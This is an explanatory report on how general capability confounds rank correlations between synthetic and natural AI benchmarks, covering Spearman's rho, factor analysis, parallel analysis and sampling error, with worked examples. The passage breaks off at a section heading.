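# General capability as a confound in correlations between synthetic and natural AI benchmarks

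## What a rank correlation between synthetic and natural tasks is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, here mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. In a synthetic task, a program writes the problem and plants a known answer in it, so scoring needs no human or AI judge. A natural task comes from work that people want done, or closely imitates it. Synthetic tasks are cheap, but people care about natural ones, so developers of synthetic tasks often defend them by showing that they rank models in much the same order as a natural task does. But models that are better overall tend to be better at nearly everything, so two tests can rank models similarly even if they have no particular skill in common.

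### A planted fact and a real report

The best-known synthetic task for language models goes by the name "needle in a haystack". A program takes a long stretch of essays, inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth, and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. Scoring can be as simple as checking whether the planted words appear in the reply. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, used a grid of 125 such problems, which varied both the depth of the needle and the length of the text, from 16,000 to roughly 500,000 tokens. (Tokens are the pieces into which a model breaks text; an English word comes to about 1.33 of them.)

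A synthetic task need not contain real prose. In one version of the benchmark that Jain and Velingker (2026) built in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, the program draws random eight-letter strings until it has a list of about 128,000 tokens, then plants a run of five strings in alphabetical order. It also breaks up any other run of that length, so there is exactly one right answer. Another version takes its words from real documents. This makes the text natural, but the task is still synthetic because people don't read documents to find alphabetical runs. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) also uses natural text for a synthetic task. It inserts invented facts about the characters into Balzac's novels, so a model gets no help from having memorised them.

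The natural counterpart is to give the model real reports and ask it the questions an analyst would ask. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) published 100 questions of this kind, 63 of them on company documents. A typical question requires comparing financial figures across several company reports. The documents total about 100,000 tokens, and no single passage states the answer. More than a dozen undergraduates worked with the firm's researchers to write and check the questions. Individual testers got 40 to 60% right at the first attempt, and the firm kept a question only if at least one tester answered it correctly.

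That is a lot of labour for 100 questions, and open-ended answers also take effort to score. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used another AI model, GPT-4o, to grade answers about books and film scripts for fluency and correctness, because counting overlapping words gave poor results. A needle test avoids this work, and a program can generate unlimited new problems at any length.

Synthetic tasks also give researchers more control. The synthetic dataset in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) fixes both the filler text and the position of each piece of evidence, so if accuracy falls as the text grows, the researchers can rule out an ambiguous question as the cause. This is harder with real reports, because a longer report also has different content and needs different questions. But synthetic tasks are less realistic. *LongBench Pro* (2026) describes roughly the same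 tradeoff, in which synthetic tasks miss real-world complexity and manual annotation is too costly to scale.

If the needle test could stand in for the questions about reports, a developer could run it on every new version of a model and save the expensive benchmark for rare occasions. To justify that, the developer needs evidence that the two tests agree, usually a rank correlation.

### Spearman's rho, and what counts as one observation

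A rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same models agree. The common choice is Spearman's rho. Rank the models from best to worst on each task, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. (With ties, the shortcut formula no longer holds exactly. The general definition is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to the ranks, with tied models sharing their average rank.)

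Rho uses only ranks, so it ignores how high the scores are. Every model could score above 95% on the needle test and below 70% on the reports, and rho could still be exactly 1. When Artificial Analysis released its questions in August 2025, the best model answered 69% of them correctly, and the firm warned that simple retrieval tests greatly overstate what models can do with long real documents. A correlation between rankings can neither support nor refute that warning, because the warning is about the level of the scores.

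People more often misunderstand the *n* in the formula, which is the number of models, not the number of questions. A needle test with 10,000 problems, run on six models, gives six observations. More problems would make each model's score more precise but would not add a seventh observation. Yen and colleagues computed their correlations over 35 models, which is a lot for this literature. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which compares models' ability to write out and recover tree-structured expressions with their published scores on other benchmarks, uses between 7 and 10 models for each correlation.

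### Six models and a trivia quiz

Suppose six models, A to F, take a synthetic task (the needle test), a natural task (the questions about company reports) and a trivia quiz with no long documents in it. The ranks below are invented, and 1 is the best.

| Model | Synthetic task | Natural task | Trivia quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
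| E | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Between the synthetic and the natural task, models B, C, E and F each move by one place. The squared differences sum to 4, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} = 0.886$$

A developer could report that in a paper. Only 12 of the 720 possible orderings of six models agree with the natural ranking at least this closely, so luck is not a very plausible explanation.

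In the same calculation for the quiz, models A, C, E and F each move by one place, the squared differences again sum to 4, and rho is again 0.886. If the developer's correlation showed that the needle test measures the ability to read company reports, this one would show that trivia questions measure it too. Nobody would believe that about trivia questions, so the correlation alone is not enough to show it for the needle test.

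The correlation is probably due to a confound, a third variable that influences both measured variables and so makes them rise and fall together. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. For language models, the suspected confound is general capability, since scores on very different benchmarks vary largely along one shared dimension. A confounded correlation is still real, and someone who knew only the children's shoe sizes could guess better than chance who reads well. But it would be a mistake to conclude that shoe size measures reading ability, or that bigger shoes would improve it.

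Kearns (2025) gives a version of the quiz problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than either does with a test of history trivia, their agreement is poor evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to correlate (convergent validity), and to correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). In the example, the developer has shown convergent validity for the needle test, but the test fails when the quiz is used to check discriminant validity.

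Published papers often omit that check, or report half of it without drawing the conclusion. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, the score for recovering expressions correlates with all four categories of external benchmark, at between 0.82 and 0.95. Each correlation seems to support the test on its own, but a score that tracks every category this closely could, like the quiz score, reflect only general capability.

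*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, reports that average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with the ranking from human evaluations. The researchers took this as a sign that the benchmarks might serve as a proxy for human evaluation. That correlation alone cannot separate skill in Basque from general capability, but the researchers also tested benchmarks in other languages. The English average had a positive correlation that was not statistically significant, and the Spanish average had none. If general capability alone explained the Basque result, the English benchmarks should have done about as well. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because a non-significant result does not prove that there is no correlation.

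### Three claims that a single number cannot separate

People who cite a rank correlation in defence of a synthetic task may have any of these in mind:

- **Prediction.** Models that rank high on the synthetic task also rank high on the natural one.
- **Added information.** The synthetic score predicts the natural ranking better than a general index of capability would. Strictly, what matters is whether the score improves the prediction for someone who already has the index. A synthetic score with a lower correlation than the index can still do that, if it catches something the index misses.
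- **Same skill.** The synthetic task and the natural task call on the same specific ability.

A high rho is direct evidence that synthetic scores predict natural ones, at least among models like those in the sample. It does not establish that the synthetic task adds information beyond general capability, or that the two tasks draw on the same skill. Evidence of added information would not establish a shared skill either, because two tests can share something that is neither general capability nor the skill of interest. For example, if some models can take in only short inputs and the evaluation software cuts off the rest, those models will do badly on both needle tests and company reports, however well they read.

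A synthetic task can test a skill that a natural task requires and still not predict how models rank on the natural task. For example, if reading a report requires finding stated facts, then a needle-in-a-haystack test measures a relevant skill. But if every model now finds the needle every time, the test can't rank them because they all get the same score.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tests all three claims on one group of models. It studies ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, but the same reasoning applies to synthetic tasks. The study ran 23 models on four of these benchmarks and on eight downstream tasks that should require common sense, such as understanding an indirect request. It also included three control benchmarks, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and a mixture of mathematics and formal logic.

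Performance could be predicted on a few of the eight tasks. WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, correlated at 0.883 with a task about tracking a character's mistaken beliefs, almost the same correlation as in the six-model example. The mathematics and logic questions play the role of the trivia quiz in that example, because they also predicted performance on the mistaken-beliefs task.

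The evidence for added information was mixed. Once Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, developer family and the control benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant, though with only 23 models the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. They then predicted the scores of each model family from the other families. For the mistaken-beliefs task, adding the commonsense scores raised the explained share of the variation to 48%. Model size and the control benchmarks alone had predicted worse than guessing the average score every time, so some of the improvement must come from how bad that baseline was.

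The evidence supported the same-skill claim least. If the benchmarks measured the distinct abilities in their descriptions, a social reasoning benchmark should best predict social tasks, and a physical reasoning benchmark should best predict physical ones. But overall, matched pairs correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs.

### Which uses need which claim

Someone who wants the strongest model overall, and has no time to test them all on reports, may only need the needle test to predict the natural ranking, regardless of why it does. But if a general index predicts that ranking equally well, they could look up the index and skip the needle test. A high rho also doesn't guarantee a good choice at the top. In the six-model example, the synthetic task and the quiz have the same rho, but a buyer who used the synthetic task would pick model A, the best on the natural task, while one who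 used the quiz would pick C, the second best. Gevers and Daelemans found that the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on a downstream task typically had only about one model in common.

Choosing between two models of about equal general capability is harder, and a high rho over the whole field is of little use here because most of it comes from easy comparisons, such as A against F. Both of the synthetic task's mistakes in the example, B against C and E against F, are between neighbours on the natural task, where a buyer with two close candidates would want help. General capability can't separate such a pair, so the synthetic score is no better than chance unless it adds information about the natural task.

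The correlation has to show even more if the synthetic task is used for diagnosis. Suppose a developer sees a poor needle score and wants to know whether the model has trouble finding facts in long documents or is weak in general. The first problem calls for work on long inputs, and the second perhaps for a bigger model. A needle score that mostly reflects general capability doesn't show which problem the model has. Training on the synthetic task is riskier still. A developer who trains a model on thousands of needle problems will almost certainly raise its needle score, but has reason to expect better answers about company reports only if the two tasks draw on the same skill and the training improves that skill rather than a trick that works only on needle problems.

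Some studies compare different setups of the same model. Belcak and colleagues, for example, compared ways of managing a model's working text to find out whether the model loses accuracy when software keeps condensing that text. A correlation across models provides little evidence about the effect of such a change, since it describes how models differ from one another and not what happens to one model under new conditions. Belcak and colleagues ran four needle-style benchmarks, but also three benchmarks of questions about long real documents, including the one from Artificial Analysis.

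## How much of the difference between models lies on one dimension

Real benchmarks behave much like the invented trivia quiz in the six-model example. The research organisation Epoch AI computed Spearman's rho for pairs of benchmarks in its public database and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, a difference of only about 0.1. Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one paragraph swaps the two category medians. This report uses the order that fits the page's conclusion. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the medians are more reliable than any single correlation. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates pushes some of the correlations up.

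Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, too many to take in at once, so the usual next step is to ask how well a single number per model could reproduce all the pairwise correlations. The methods come from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying general ability to explain this.

### From a table of scores to components

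Take a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analysis then has four steps.

1. **Standardise.** Subtract each column's average from its scores and divide by the column's standard deviation. Otherwise a benchmark with scores between 20% and 90% would count for more than one with scores between 60% and 70%.
2. **Correlate.** Compute the correlation of every column with every other. For *K* benchmarks this gives a *K* × *K* matrix with ones on the diagonal.
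3. **Extract components.** A component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, up to *K* components.
4. **Decide how many to keep.** Most of the disagreement in this literature comes from this step.

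In the language of matrices, the weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, and the variance of each component is the matching eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *K*, and the first component's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue.

In the six-model example, the needle test and the quiz each correlate at 0.886 with the report questions, and at 0.829 with each other. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.734, 0.171 and 0.095, so the first component accounts for 2.734 / 3, or 91%, of the variance. Its weights are 0.57 for the needle test, 0.57 for the quiz and 0.59 for the report questions, so it is nearly a plain average of the three tests.

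### Total variance and shared variance

Principal component analysis, the procedure above, only summarises the scores. Factor analysis starts from a model of where they come from. With a single factor, the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

$$z_{ij} = \ell_j\, g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here *g* is the general capability factor, the one dimension on which models differ across all the benchmarks. The loading $\ell_j$ is the correlation between the benchmark's scores and the factor. The rest of the score is the specific part, *u*, which contains measurement error and any skill that the benchmark doesn't share with the others. The analyst picks the loadings so that the factor alone reproduces the correlations between benchmarks as closely as possible.

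*One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a principal component is built to account for total variance, so it includes some of each benchmark's own noise along with the variance the benchmarks share. A factor accounts only for the shared variance.

The table for the six-model example supports three different percentages. The factor loadings are 0.91 for the needle test, 0.97 for the report questions and 0.91 for the quiz. The mean of their squares is 0.87, so the factor accounts for 87% of the total variance, compared with 91% for the first component. The factor also accounts for 100% of the *shared* variance, because it reproduces all three correlations exactly.

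The gap between component and factor is easy to calculate when every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*. The factor's share of the total variance is then *r*, and the first component's share is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

The first component also absorbs some of the variance specific to individual benchmarks. With five benchmarks and a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between each pair, the shared variance is 50% of the total, but the first component accounts for 60%. With 30 benchmarks the difference almost vanishes. A first component computed from four or five benchmarks therefore always slightly overstates how much variance they share.

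The share of variance attributed to one factor can depend heavily on the denominator. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested language models on eight tasks in Danish. The first principal component accounted for 75% of the variance. In their factor analysis of 83 models, the first factor accounted for 93% and the second for 7%. Those figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of the variance that the two factors explain together. Yet in the paper's summary, one factor is said to explain 95% of the variance in performance, which a reader could easily take for a share of the total.

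### Deciding how many to keep

The oldest rule, Kaiser's, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. But in any finite set of models, even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance. The first component captures as much variance as possible, including what benchmarks share by chance, so its eigenvalue is above 1 even in pure noise, and the rule keeps it.

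Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, measures how far above 1 an eigenvalue can rise by chance. The analyst generates thousands of tables of the same size with no real relationships in them, for instance by shuffling each column of the real table separately, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst keeps the first component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, the second only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalues, and so on.

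The thresholds can be surprisingly high. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated them for several small tables. With 7 models and 5 benchmarks, the threshold for the first eigenvalue was 2.89, or 58% of the variance, so five unrelated benchmarks would yield a "general factor" at least that strong about one time in twenty. With 22 models and 4 benchmarks, the threshold was 1.81, or 45%.

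In most real tables, the first eigenvalue is well above its threshold. In *One Capability or Many?*, which analyses economic benchmarks for frontier models, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The models are now very old, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, and the newest date from January 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which adds factors only while the improvement in fit justifies the added complexity, gave three factors.

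The team interpreted the three factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Together they explained 82% of the variance; the separate figures are rounded. Two program-generated puzzles, one in abstract symbols and one in ordinary language, loaded on the reasoning factor alongside school arithmetic problems. But 29 models are few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, with one standard index at 0.70 when researchers usually want 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis, which the team chose because it handles small samples better, grouped the tasks similarly.

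Of the three factors, comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a general factor could underlie all three. But language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removing near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. Human mental tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

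A model with four narrower abilities under a general one was expected to fit, but it gave impossible results (negative variances). Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a fit index of 0.81 against a target of 0.95. The model that finally worked had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading tests, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. Its general factor accounts for 66% of the total variance, and the average loading on that factor is 0.81.

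Ilić and Gignac say that their narrow set of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests were assembled from parts of one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and some of those parts correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. The sample of models was also narrow, since most were small public ones, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Predicting other tasks from a few components

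*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the components to fit scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves with the computing power spent on training. Researchers normally have to train a series of models to fit a scaling law. Ruan and colleagues instead used the scores of 77 existing models, from 21 families, on eight standard benchmarks. All 77 were "base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

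The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

To predict performance on a new task, they take each model's position on the three components, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and fit

$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \alpha + \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3$$

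where *E* is the model's error on the new task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from models whose scores on the new task are already known. For a stronger model, one then needs only its eight ordinary benchmark scores. The left-hand side turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve, so a task that weak models always fail and strong ones suddenly pass can still follow a smooth formula.

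Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same compute, but the same components described all of them.

The formula, with constants fitted only on models weaker than GPT-3.5, accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out many steps in a software environment. None of the eight benchmarks tests anything like that, so, like the trivia quiz, they can predict performance on a natural-looking task quite different from them. But the fit also suggested that agent performance depended mainly on programming ability, and not only on a model's overall level.

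### Larger and newer samples

The best recent counterpart to Ilić and Gignac's study is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which includes a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

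Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a more varied collection of benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video understanding, computer use and a factory-building game. The first component accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about half, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five nearest neighbours, which may have created some of this regularity.

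The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to agent tasks and negative weights to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was called "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks it reflects a choice by Anthropic to concentrate on agentic coding.

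Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark tables would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, where what a model learns from a synthetic task need not carry over to other tasks. I'd guess few people who want to train on such a task would welcome that.

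Krakauer asks whether the general factor changes over time. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science), the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Progress over time explains some of this, since later models do better at everything. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

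Krakauer also analysed shorter periods separately. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, which may be right, but each figure is based on only seven models, so swapping one or two could change it substantially. Another possible explanation is that as the best models approach full marks on the older benchmarks, their scores bunch together and the correlations weaken. In an analysis of four benchmarks, the share falls further, to 64%, for models released from September 2024 on, but only four models in that group have complete scores. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor there descriptive, because parallel analysis can't be run on so few models. In the seven analyses where he could run it, parallel analysis never retained a second component.

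### One dimension, three or eight

Other studies report different numbers of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight, including instruction following, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Kearns, who also includes model size in some of the statistical models, settled on five. Part of the disagreement comes from how studies decide which factors to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors together explain at least 85% of the variance. This requirement adds factors whenever the first explains less than 85%, whether or not the added factors can be distinguished from chance.

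*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies several rules for choosing the number of factors to the same eight measures, and the answer depends on the rule. One version of parallel analysis kept two factors and another kept three. One index of fit also favoured three, but on a different index no number of factors fitted well enough. The paper concludes only that there are at least two.

Holm and colleagues compared Kaiser's rule with parallel analysis on five collections of benchmarks, as they stood in January 2025:

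| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | First factor | Second factor | Kept by Kaiser's rule | Kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate (Danish) | 83 | 8 | 93% | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 88% | 12% | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, full | 199 | 24 | 77% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite (English) | 90 | 10 | 78% | 19% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (English) | 2,859 | 6 | 97% | 3% | 1 | 2 |

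In the last row, a second factor with 3% of the variance passed parallel analysis, while in Krakauer's table of 19 models a second component with nearly 7% failed. With thousands of models, chance produces only tiny patterns, so parallel analysis can detect a weak but real factor that it would miss with 19. When it keeps only one dimension, there may be no second one, or there may be too few models to detect it.

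The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers 23 tasks, all in cybersecurity, and finds that the first component accounts for 95% of the variance, though across only 10 models. *CogBattery* (2026) uses a broad set of cognitive psychology tasks and finds that the first component accounts for only 39%. Its analysis keeps two dimensions, but only one when limited to 12 key measures.

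Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. Few current benchmarks score plain text prediction, and the factor can't appear in a table without such tests, whatever method the analyst uses to count factors.

The same data can sometimes be described with either one factor or several. Factor analysts usually rotate their factors, re-dividing the shared variance among them to make each easier to interpret. *One Capability or Many?* warns that a rotation that forces the factors to be uncorrelated spreads a strong general factor over several artificially separate ones. If the rotation lets the factors correlate, the general part shows up in the correlations between them. For instance, when Ilić and Gignac tried two factors, these correlated at 0.78.

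A more practical test is to hide some scores and see how many dimensions predict them best. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this for 84 models and 133 benchmarks and found that two dimensions worked best. The first ordered models by overall capability and correlated positively with 131 of the 133 benchmarks. The second separated benchmarks by subject. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components passed parallel analysis. In that study, the best number of dimensions for prediction varied with the setting.

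Studies of ordinary capability benchmarks nearly always find a strong first dimension. The number of further dimensions depends on the rule used to count them, the benchmarks and the models, so a study that reports this number needs to report all three.

### What the first component leaves out

Even if one dimension explains 75% of the variance, the remaining 25% can reflect real differences between models rather than noise. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the second dimension helped to predict hidden scores, which noise shouldn't do. Noise also shouldn't follow training choices, but in Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

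Repeated measurement is a more direct way to check for noise, because noise doesn't repeat. In *CogBattery*, scores from separate halves or versions of a task agreed at 0.87 or better for all but one task. Measurement error that small can't explain most of the 61% of variance that the first component didn't account for.

Even in the 156-model study, the 25% of variance specific to a benchmark is large, and it is what matters to a buyer choosing between two models with similar general capability. If 25% of a benchmark's variance is specific, the specific part has half the standard deviation of the whole score, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the specific part has one of 5 points, and the difference between two models with the same general capability has one of about 7 points.

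Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on their picture-based reasoning puzzles were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. This contrast is fragile because the 0.87 comes from six models and is the largest of several correlations they tried.

The opposite mistake is to treat an artifact of the calculation as real structure in the remaining correlations. After Krakauer removed the first component from his five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets partly as a trade-off between skills. But subtracting a component that is close to the average of *K* benchmarks pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of −1/(*K* − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks, even if what remains is pure noise. The pattern within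 the correlations is better evidence of structure. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs also had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed the time trend instead.

A component or shared factor can only reflect what several benchmarks have in common. If a table contains only one test of long documents, skill with long documents can't form a separate factor, however precisely the test measures it. The skill is instead counted in the part of that benchmark's scores that it doesn't share with the others, along with measurement error. *From Benchmarks to Skills* could report a factor for long-document comprehension only because several of its tasks drew on that skill. A one-factor result from a table without such tasks doesn't show whether a needle test and a set of questions about company reports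 share a skill separate from general capability.

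## How a shared factor makes unrelated tasks correlate

Scores on a needle test and on a set of questions about company reports can correlate because both depend on general capability, and also because the parts of the scores specific to each test may be related. In the one-factor model these two contributions add up, so the loadings are enough to calculate how much correlation general capability produces by itself.

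### The correlation in two parts

Let *X* be the standardised synthetic score, with loading *a*, and *Y* the standardised natural score, with loading *b*. Then

$$X = a\,g + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e_X, \qquad Y = b\,g + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;e_Y$$

Here *g* is the general capability factor, and $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are the specific parts, rescaled to a variance of 1. The square roots keep the variance of each whole score at 1. The specific parts don't correlate with *g*, but they may correlate with each other, and *s* is that correlation.

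The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. Multiplying out *XY* gives four terms. The one with $g^2$ averages to *ab*. Two others multiply *g* by a specific part and average to zero. The last multiplies the two specific parts, which brings in *s*. So

$$r(X,Y) = ab + s\,\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}$$

Suppose *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.85. If the specific parts are unrelated (*s* = 0), the correlation between the scores is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If the specific parts correlate at 0.5, a substantial link, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.88. The increase is only 0.115 because so little of either score is specific.

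The next table keeps *b* at 0.85 and varies the loading of the synthetic task.

| Loading of the synthetic task | *s* = −0.5 | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

A synthetic task with a loading of 0.50 on the shared factor and a specific link to the natural task correlates with it at 0.65, while one with a loading of 0.90 and no specific link correlates at 0.77. A developer who picks the synthetic task with the highest correlation would therefore pick the one with no specific link.

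Loadings this high are common. Haznitrama and colleagues found loadings above 0.76 for every benchmark, so general capability alone would make any two of them correlate at 0.58 or more. Ilić and Gignac found loadings between 0.64 and 0.96, with the highest for a group of mathematics tests. Two tests with the average loading in that study, 0.81, would correlate at 0.66 even if they had nothing else in common.

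The data also contain a positive *s*. The weaker factor, for knowledge and reading tests, had an average loading of 0.50. Two tests with average loadings on both factors would correlate at 0.81² + 0.50², or 0.91, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.73. So specific links between benchmarks exist, and some are strong, but detecting one requires comparing the 0.91 correlation with the 0.66 that general capability alone would have produced.

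### The null value is not zero

Statistical software normally tests a correlation against zero. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.765 is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01) even if all of it comes from general capability.

A null value of zero makes sense only if unrelated tests don't correlate. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how benchmarks relate to one another, states this assumption as a statistical model in which each benchmark measures its own ability and no two abilities correlate. It calls this the naive assumption behind many leaderboards and uses the model as a baseline. In the model at the opposite extreme, one general factor accounts for everything the test questions share apart from error. A claim of task-specific validity should be tested against this second model. The null value is then *ab*, the product of the loadings, and the developer has to show that the correlation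 is higher.

In the six-model example, the needle test and the report questions have loadings of 0.91 and 0.97. Their product before rounding is 0.886, the same as the correlation the developer reported. This match doesn't prove that *s* is zero, because with only three tests, a single factor's three loadings can usually be chosen to fit the three correlations perfectly. Any specific link between two of the tests is then counted in their loadings. To estimate the loadings separately from the link, the developer would need more tests, preferably including several unrelated to long documents.

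### Sampling error with a dozen models

Even if the loadings were known exactly, a typical study would have trouble telling 0.88 from 0.765. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For *n* independent models, *z* has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For *r* = 0.88, *z* is 1.376. With 12 models the standard error is 0.333, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.722 to 2.029, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.62 to 0.97. The gap of 0.115 between a substantial specific link and none is about a third of the width of that correlation interval.

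If the observed correlation is 0.88, a study would need about 32 independent models for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 0.765. It would need about 62 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.88 and 0.765. Models from the same family aren't independent, so a study that includes them would need more.

These are Pearson correlations, while most comparisons of synthetic and natural tasks report Spearman's rho. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, the conversion for large samples is

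$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

If the scores are bivariate normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.765 corresponds to a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75, and 0.88 corresponds to 0.87. The two measures never differ by more than about 0.02 under this assumption, so the argument also holds for rank correlations. The confidence interval for a rank correlation is usually a little wider.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared each of their three psychological tests with an outside benchmark meant to require the same ability. In one test, a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with scores on questions about long passages. In another, the model sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning, and its scores correlated at 0.24 with those on a test of switching between tasks. They suggest that the outside benchmarks are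 less demanding because each question requires the skill only once. But both correlations come from only ten models, and their 95% intervals are roughly −0.27 to 0.83 and −0.46 to 0.76, which are consistent with either a strong link or none. The third test, which uses picture puzzles, correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, but this result comes from six models and has an interval of 0.20 to 0.99.

### When a synthetic score does not correlate

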